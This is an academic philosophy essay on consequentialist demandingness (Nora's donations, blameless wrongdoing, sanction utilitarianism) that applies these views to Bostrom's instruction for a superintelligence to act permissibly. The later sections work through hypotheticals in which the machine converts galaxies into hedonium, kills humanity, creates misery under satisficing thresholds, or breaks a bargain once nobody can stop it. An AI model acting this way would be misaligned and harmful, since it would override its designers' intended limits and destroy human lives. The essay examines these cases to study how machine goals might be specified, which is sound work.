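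Gitlesen (2016), in *Doing the Best We Can't*, defends a different way of clearing Clare. People are never required to do what they can't do, and he thinks this applies to combinations too. If the best motives make it impossible to do the best act, nobody ought to have those motives and also do that act. On this view Clare does nothing wrong, whereas an excuse would only free her from blame. Gitlesen accepts that if psychopaths can't be moved by moral considerations, they never do anything wrong, which is a serious drawback of his view. Parfit instead holds that Clare acts wrongly, and he thinks it is enough that people can always avoid doing what deserves blame.

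### Whether Nora can use Clare's excuse

Clare's defence depends on her having one of the best possible sets of motives. Nora does C instead of D to save herself 8 units, and things would probably go better if she cared slightly more about strangers. Parfit allows that in a world with few pure do-gooders, consequentialism may imply that he should try to become one, even if this means avoiding close personal ties. The less other people give, the harder it is for Nora to claim that her motives are the best possible.

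Mulgan reaches a similar conclusion about Affluent. She has known for years that she would face choices like this, and could probably have trained herself to be more generous. Even if she couldn't, she chose to have children, knowing that they would take time and money that could do much more good elsewhere. If she deserves blame for that choice, so do most well-off parents.

Judging people by the effects of their motives can also excuse someone who plainly deserves blame. In another of Mulgan's cases, a warlord's campaign so alarms the rest of the world that countries learn to cooperate and then stop several worse dictators. By this standard, it would have been wrong for her to lose her ambition, since the world would have been worse without it. We could still blame her if she didn't foresee the good results. But in one version she does foresee them, and carries on only because she expects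 to die before anyone defeats her.

A maximizer can defend Nora better with the theory of blame that Chappell borrows, on which people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. Few people would say that someone who gives up 10 units of her own good to provide 80 for others shows too little concern. On this theory, Nora would deserve blame for keeping everything (A) but not for B or C. She would also deserve blame for E, since choosing the better charity would have required no extra sacrifice. Chappell, however, uses the theory to say what people are obligated to do, so for him B and C aren't wrong in the sense that concerns obligation.

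### The link between wrongness and blame

Many philosophers think that judging an act wrong is partly a judgment about blame. In *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (2022), Howard Nye sets out Allan Gibbard's account of blame, on which someone is blameworthy if it is fitting for her to feel guilty and for others to be angry with her. Nye reports that Stephen Darwall and Portmore think wrongness and blameworthiness are conceptually connected. Justin D'Arms includes both Gibbard's and John Skorupski's work among theories that explain evaluation through fitting attitudes. Skorupski, Gibbard and Darwall all connect wrongness to the blame that would be fitting if the agent had no excuse.

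The last condition matters because an excuse, as Brink and Nelkin (2024) put it, "renders blame inappropriate". Gibbard's example is a grieving person who lashes out at a friend offering condolences. This may be wrong, but grief excuses it. So these philosophers can accept that some wrong acts are blameless. Their view is a problem for the maximizer because Nora has nothing like grief to excuse her:

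1. If an act is wrong, anyone who does it knowingly, freely and without an excuse deserves blame.
2. Nora does C knowingly, freely and without an excuse.
3. She doesn't deserve blame.
4. So C isn't wrong.

The maximizing rule implies that C is wrong, so if the argument is sound, the rule is false.

A maximizer might say that Nora does have an excuse, because D would require her to sacrifice 8 more units. But grief excuses people by making it hard for them to control themselves, and Nora is calm. An excuse that depends on how much more the better act would require her to sacrifice also looks very like Scheffler's permission. If it covered shortfalls of up to six times the extra sacrifice, it would excuse B and C, which his rule permits, but not A or E, which it forbids. The maximizer would need to explain why Nora has only an excuse for C and not a permission to do it.

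Another reply is that Nora does deserve blame. Nye emphasizes that analysing wrongness through fitting feelings leaves open which acts are wrong, and that utilitarianism might still be true. A maximizer can therefore accept the link and say that guilt is fitting whenever someone knowingly does less than the best. Since C falls only 12 units short, Nora might deserve very little blame, perhaps too little for anyone to mention. This reply is consistent, and it is hard to tell by intuition whether someone deserves no blame or almost none. But Portmore's man would then deserve some blame for refusing to die so that other people could gain one more utile than he would lose. The reply also gives up the original defence that many wrong acts deserve no blame.

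The maximizer could instead deny that wrongness has this connection with blame. Parfit thinks the connection usually holds and fails only in special cases such as Clare's. But under the maximizing rule, people do wrong whenever they do less good than they could, which for most well-off people is many times a day. Mulgan is suspicious of a theory on which morally blameless people so often knowingly do wrong. Parfit also uses "blameworthy" as a synonym for "subjectively wrong" a few pages before he introduces Clare.

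He suggests that non-consequentialists perhaps shouldn't object to calling Clare's act wrong if the word "does not have its usual implications". If calling C wrong doesn't imply that Nora should feel guilty or that anyone may reproach her, it seems to mean only that she could have done something better, which nearly everyone accepts. Scalar consequentialists accept it too, and so does Chappell, who separates what Nora has most reason to do from what she is obligated to do.

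Nye thinks an act is wrong if the agent ought to feel obligated beforehand not to do it, in the way that someone who sees a person in trouble feels that she "just can't" leave. This link doesn't depend on blame after the event. He also distinguishes mandatory feelings from merely justified ones. Someone who dies to save a younger stranger may fittingly feel obligated to do it, but would not be making a mistake if he didn't feel this. The same could be true of Nora and D. She could reasonably feel that she had to give nearly everything, as heroes often say they had to act, although C would not be wrong. A maximizer would have to say that the feeling is mandatory in every choice with a single best act.

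### What the critics wanted

The distinction between wrongness and blame largely answers people who dislike the maximizing rule because it seems to condemn decent people like Nora. It does less to answer those who object to what the rule requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these critics can say that they object to what morality says people must do, as well as what it says others may blame them for. Nora still has only one permissible act, and she still can't go beyond her duty by doing it.

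The difference is clearest before she acts. If she asks whether she may do C, the maximizer has to answer that she may not, although nobody should blame her if she does. She could choose among the blameless acts, but she would then be treating B, C and D just as other people treat permissible acts. Mulgan concludes that blameless wrongdoing narrows the gap between consequentialism and what we think about people like Affluent, and so weakens the demandingness objection. He adds that critics who care most about acts will be satisfied only if consequentialists admit that she does no wrong.

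### Mill's definition

A utilitarian can make that admission if blame determines which acts are wrong. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill observed that we call an act wrong only if we think the person who does it ought to be punished, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by her own conscience. According to *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, Mill used this idea to allow for imperfection and partiality. He separated immorality from "simple inexpediency", which is often only a failure to help people who have no recognized claim on us. Nora's C would then be inexpedient, because she could have done more good, but not immoral.

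Philosophers call the resulting theory sanction utilitarianism. In its simplest form, an act is wrong if and only if punishing it, even just by reproach or guilt, would have better consequences than not punishing it. Suppose that reproaching Nora always causes 20 units of guilt and bad feeling, and that her next gift then makes up 40% of this one's shortfall. The benefit of reproaching her would be 32.8 units for A and 20.8 for E, both more than the harm, so both acts are wrong. The benefit would be 17.6 for B, 4.8 for C and nothing for D, so she may do any of these three.

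Unlike satisficing, this theory can permit B and forbid E even when the worse charity improves and E is worth 40. Nora would lose nothing by changing charities, so reproach is more likely to work. If reproach recovered 80% of E's shortfall of 42, it would gain 33.6 units, and E would still be wrong and B still permissible.

But useful blame isn't always deserved. Sanction utilitarianism implies that nothing Nora did would be wrong if she ignored all criticism, because reproaching her would be pointless. It also implies that D would be wrong, although it is the best act, if criticizing her for it would shame her colleagues into giving much more. A sanction utilitarian can avoid these results by asking which general practice of blame would have the best consequences, but this makes the theory much like Hooker's rule consequentialism and open to the same objections.

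Sanction utilitarians also have to say when people ought to punish, since punishing is itself an act. If people must punish whenever this has the best consequences, the maximizing rule applies to Nora's critics but not to Nora. If the critics do wrong only when someone ought to punish them for failing to punish her, we have to ask when that person ought to punish, and so on without end.

Using deserved blame instead of useful blame avoids both problems. If Nora would deserve blame only for A and E, she may do B, C or D, however she or her colleagues would react to criticism. But this view requires an account of when people deserve blame, and a consequentialist can't get one just by asking what blaming them would achieve.

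## How much room each view leaves an AI told to act permissibly

Views that permit the same number of Nora's acts often do so for different reasons, and those reasons matter more when the agent is a machine. The table uses the numbers we chose earlier for each view.

| View | Acts Nora may do | What gives her a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing consequentialism | D | Nothing, unless acts tie for best |
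| Maximizing with gaps in the ranking (margin of 15) | C, D | Inexact comparisons |
| Satisficing at 80% of the best | C, D | A cut-off below the best |
| Satisficing at 35% of the best | B, C, D, E | A lower cut-off |
| Scalar consequentialism | No fixed set | The standard people have in mind |
| Chappell's rule (ceiling of 1) | B, C, D | The effort that giving takes |
| Scheffler's rule (M = 6) | B, C, D | Her own losses |
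| Portmore's two rankings (own costs × 6) | B, C, D | Her own losses |
| Sanction utilitarianism | B, C, D | How she responds to reproach |

The four views that permit exactly B, C and D, as ordinary opinion does, all depend on facts about Nora herself. Bostrom's permissibility instruction applies to a machine, and the same facts may not be true of it.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

In Bostrom's example, a machine that knew hedonistic consequentialism was true would fill the reachable universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, even though people would die as a result. Bostrom would rather leave one galaxy out of about a hundred billion unconverted, although he admits that this means he doesn't always put permissibility first.

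If every galaxy would yield the same amount of pleasure, sparing one loses about one part in 10¹¹ of the best total. The absolute loss is still enormous, since on Häggström's illustrative figures 10²⁴ beings would live where 10⁴⁵ happier ones could have. He asks whether this choice would not be far more immoral than everything people have ever done on Earth. He also compares pointing to the small fraction lost with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. One person is a larger share of seven billion people than one galaxy is of a hundred billion.

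Häggström isn't recommending hedonium. He shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, and admits that in such extreme circumstances the argument about fractions might persuade him too. He only denies that someone who chose this way would be giving morality great weight.

He is right if pleasure adds up the way Bostrom's definition of hedonistic consequentialism requires. On that theory, a galaxy full of pleasure is worth the same however many others there are. The fraction would matter if extra pleasure were worth less the more there already was, but then the theory in the example would be false.

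### What a 99% threshold lets through

A satisficer who uses the comparative rule can appeal to the fraction without changing the theory of value. Suppose the machine makes the best possible use of every galaxy it doesn't leave free. The table shows how many it may leave free, first on Bostrom's count of galaxies and then on a lower count of 20 billion.

| Threshold | Free galaxies out of 100 billion | Free galaxies out of 20 billion |
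|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 billion | 2 billion |
| 99% | 1 billion | 200 million |
| 99.9999% | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 99.999999999% | 1 | None |

Even a satisficer who is almost a maximizer can therefore permit the machine to spare the Milky Way. The starting point for measuring value made a large difference in Nora's case but matters little here, because all the good in human history is tiny compared with the pleasure that a hundred billion galaxies could hold.

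But the same threshold also permits waste on the same scale. At 99%, the machine may leave a billion galaxies empty for no reason. It may also fill some of them with misery. If a galaxy of misery is as bad as a galaxy of hedonium is good, each one loses two galaxies' worth of value, so the machine may create up to 500 million of them. It may also convert the Milky Way and leave a billion other galaxies untouched, since the rule doesn't specify which ones to spare.

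The machine might still do terrible things if humanity's idealized wishes settle which permissible act it chooses. People presumably wouldn't wish for galaxies of misery, but even idealized wishes might be hateful, and a satisficing threshold would hardly restrain them. On Häggström's figures, the best total is about 10⁵⁶ happy beings, so the deaths of everyone alive today would reduce it by less than one part in 10⁴⁶. If humanity's idealized wishes called for a planet devoted to cruelty, the satisficing rule would let the machine provide it.

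The result also depends on how we divide up the machine's choices. If it chose separately for each galaxy, it would have to achieve 99% of the best result in the Milky Way too, and so could not spare it. The people living there would be safe only if the machine decided about all the galaxies together, even though nothing that happens in the other galaxies affects them.

Häggström also describes a case in which a percentage threshold may leave no room at all. Suppose every sentient being's life contains more suffering than pleasure, and people are wrong to think they are happy. The best possible total is then zero, and the machine can reach it only by exterminating everyone. Since 99% of zero is zero, the satisficing rule requires extermination as well. If we measured improvement from the present instead, the machine could leave 1% of the surplus suffering in place, which would let a few people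 live.

### A machine with nothing to lose

Scheffler's rule counts only the agent's own sacrifices. In Bostrom's case, the people die and the machine sacrifices nothing. If the machine would sacrifice nothing whatever it did, the allowed shortfall is M × 0, which is zero, and the rule permits only the best act.

Other rules that depend on the agent have similar results. If an AI has no interests of its own, Portmore's two rankings are the same, and it must do whatever is best for everyone else. If it needs no willpower to act, every act lies below Chappell's ceiling, and it must again do the best one. On the simplest version of sanction utilitarianism, by contrast, nothing the AI did would be wrong if reproach had no effect on it, because reproaching it would be pointless.

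We would need a further argument to apply people's permissions to a machine. One possibility is that the machine acts on their behalf. Suppose Nora is ill and asks a friend to make her donation. If she may do C, her friend may surely do C for her, even though the 8 units she saves make no difference to him. A machine that follows humanity's wishes might likewise be entitled to protect human interests as much as people are. But Bostrom's instruction refers to acts that are "morally permissible for the AI". The designers would have to refer instead to what is permissible for the people it acts for, and explain why those people may jointly refuse a sacrifice.

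Even then, a multiplier of 6 wouldn't let people keep the Milky Way. Suppose 10²⁴ people could live there and would each lose one unit by giving it up, while 10⁴⁵ other beings would each gain at least one. M would have to be about 10²¹ to permit the people to refuse. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes how, in general, digital minds far better than humans at turning resources into well-being could make the world more valuable but also make common moral norms much more demanding for everyone else.

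Hurka's sliding scale might do better. If morality can never require anyone to accept being killed, people could refuse however much others would gain. This would protect their lives, and perhaps enough of the solar system to live in, but it's less clear that it would entitle them to a whole galaxy.

The demandingness objection is in one way stronger here than in Nora's case. Sobel replied that people who go without help have the larger complaint. But if the machine spares the Milky Way, the 10⁴⁵ happy beings never exist and so can't complain, whereas if it doesn't, about eight billion people lose their lives. A hedonistic consequentialist will say that only total happiness matters, not complaints. Someone who disagrees for this reason is rejecting that view as well as the maximizing rule.

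### Limits that hold at any scale

A ban on killing would protect people better than a threshold or a permission, but it would have to be absolute or nearly so. With Portmore's multiplier of 500, killing eight billion people would be as bad as four trillion ordinary deaths, which 10⁴⁵ happy lives would still far outweigh.

An absolute ban on killing doesn't by itself leave room for human wishes. If the machine must do as much good as it can without killing anyone, only one act is permissible whenever one is best. It would have to leave people what they need to survive and convert the rest into whatever does the most good. The satisficing ethics Bostrom describes leaves more room, because it permits any act that conforms to "a few basic moral constraints". The machine could then spare one galaxy, give people all of them, or leave the universe as it is.

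Of the views that give human wishes ample room, this is the only one that also restrains odious wishes on a planetary scale. But a consequentialist can't accept it, because it makes the machine's duties independent of how much good it could do. It also permits something like the waste in Nora's act E, since the machine could leave a sick child without a cure it could provide without any sacrifice, unless one of the constraints is a duty to help.

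Even without constraints, gaps in the ranking might leave an AI some room. If hedonism is true, there is little reason to expect gaps, because there is only one kind of good. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are also good, a galaxy of human civilizations and a galaxy of bliss might be impossible to rank, and the maximizing rule would then permit either. But the gap would have to be extremely wide, because one option contains 10²¹ times as many happy beings as the other, and we already found it hard to believe that the acts B and D couldn't be ranked.

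### How narrow the range of near-best futures is

The number of futures a threshold permits also depends on the theory of value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the range of futures humanity might reach, if it survives, comes close to the best. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%, with extinction counted as zero.

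Moorhouse and MacAskill are not proposing a rule about which acts are permissible. Their essay is part of a series from the research organisation Forethought, and in the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explicitly denies claiming that people should always maximize the good, whatever the sacrifice or the means. But a satisficer with a 90% threshold would permit roughly the futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill call near-best.

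They begin with theories on which value is proportional to the resources put to good use, such as a hedonism that adds up pleasure. They count 20 billion galaxies that we could affect, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also expect the very best uses of matter and energy to be far better than almost any other, so even a universe full of free and happy people might achieve only a small part of that value.

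This is compatible with the large numbers of free galaxies in the table. Under a 90% threshold, people can use two billion galaxies as they like, but the use of the other 18 billion is fixed. The machine could easily agree if humanity's idealized wishes were to keep one galaxy, but it would have to refuse if they were to fill the universe with many different civilizations.

On some theories, value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, and mostly live in our solar system. Someone might think this is at least half as good as any future could be. Suppose a future with g star systems like this is worth g/(g + 1), so that one system achieves 50% of the limit and 99 achieve 99%. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a satisficer with a 99% threshold could leave almost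 all of them for other uses. A maximizer still couldn't spare any, because each extra system adds a little value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think few plausible theories are this relaxed. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and there is a lot of life elsewhere, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, value is again roughly proportional to resources. A theory avoids this only if its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, and they think such theories face serious problems.

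Such a theory also has to deal with suffering. It could cap the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, then subtract one from the other. If b star systems of misery subtract b/(b + 1), a single one among 10²² loses half of all possible value. To stay above 99%, the machine could allow at most about a hundredth of a star system's worth of misery in the whole universe. It might then be unable to leave the Milky Way to people, since ordinary human lives contain pain and hedonium doesn't. A commenter on KatjaGrace's (2015) *Superintelligence 24*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, noticed a similar difficulty. A life of noble struggle might be ideal on one moral view and bad on another, so some views can't coexist even in different galaxies.

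The other way is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the ceiling. This leaves a lot of room, since a future could contain a great deal of suffering and still pass. But it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out the good in several million others, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easily satisfied theories are unlikely to be true.

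They also offer a simple model of why near-best futures might be rare, in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, which they treat as the best feasible value. About 1.5% of futures achieve half of that value, and fewer than 0.2% achieve 90% of it. The post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

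A future can be rare among the possible ones and still be likely if someone aims for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people design them. A superintelligence could presumably hit a similarly narrow target. But if it is told to act permissibly, a narrow range of permissible futures limits what people could wish for and get.

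A threshold would be easier to defend if futures fell into two groups, with little in between. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses this possibility because it would justify focusing entirely on preventing existential catastrophes, a policy the paper rejects. If it were true, any threshold between the two groups would permit the same futures, so 90% would be no more arbitrary than 80%. The five-factor model has no such gap, so each threshold permits a different set of futures.

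The machine might also be unsure which theory of value is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally probable theories, two of which value the common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9. But averaging these numbers assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more plausible methods give the third theory, which puts no ceiling on value, more influence over choices among good futures. This would make the machine stricter.

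### If "permissible" has no fixed meaning

On the scalar view, "permissible" has no place in the basic moral theory, so the machine might decide that its instruction has no clear meaning and shut itself down, as Bostrom's wording requires in that case. But the instruction ends by telling it to follow the intended meaning, so on Norcross's account of ordinary talk, it could instead try to find out which standard the designers had in mind. If they were committed maximizers, it could do only the best act, but if they meant "no worse than leaving people alone", it could do almost anything humanity might want.

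The machine must also shut down if people acted impermissibly in creating a machine with this goal. If maximizing consequentialism is true, they could easily have done so. Suppose they could have built the same machine a year earlier, and it would then have reached slightly more of the universe. Building it later was wrong. But according to maximalism, creating a machine with this goal was still permissible if it was part of the best course of action open to them, even if they went about it too slowly. If some other goal would have led to a better outcome, creating a machine with this goal was impermissible even under maximalism, and the machine has to shut down. It would then never make any hedonium, so people would survive because maximizing consequentialism was true, even though the theory had seemed to threaten them.

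Bostrom considers other wordings that leave out permissibility, including one that tells the machine to do whatever people would have had most reason to ask it to do. He warns that this amounts to the rightness instruction if people always have most reason to do what is morally best. Chappell accepts that they do, so his theory would leave no room for human wishes under this wording, even though it permits Nora three acts.

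### Choosing the goal instead of the act

The designers choose from different options than the machine does, so maximizing consequentialism may require them to build a machine that spares the Milky Way. Bostrom notes that if the morally best plan is so demanding that it has no chance of success, it might be morally better to promote one that is nearly as good and more likely to succeed. Sparing the Milky Way gives up only one part in 10¹¹ of the value, so raising the chance of success from 50% to 50.000000001% is enough to give it the better expected result. An increase of at least that size seems very likely, since people are presumably more willing to support a project that won't kill them.

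In Grace's reading group, the commenter diegocaleiro defended the Milky Way plan partly for this reason, and suggested that we are more likely to create such a machine safely if we get to use some of the galaxy's resources. He also thought it "profoundly uncaring" to deny people one galaxy after they had done so much good everywhere else. Grace doubted that anyone needs to choose a moral instruction first, because if people care about morality, a machine that followed their idealized wishes would look into it anyway and give it as much weight as they wanted.

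However, telling the machine to act permissibly would not make it keep the bargain. Once nobody could stop the machine, it would be able to convert the Milky Way, and doing so would have the best consequences, so every other act would be wrong. The designers would have to write the exception into the machine's goal. By the maximizing rule, they would then act rightly in building the machine, even though it would act wrongly for as long as it left the galaxy alone. Parfit similarly thought it would be wrong for Clare to lose the love that leads her to do wrong.
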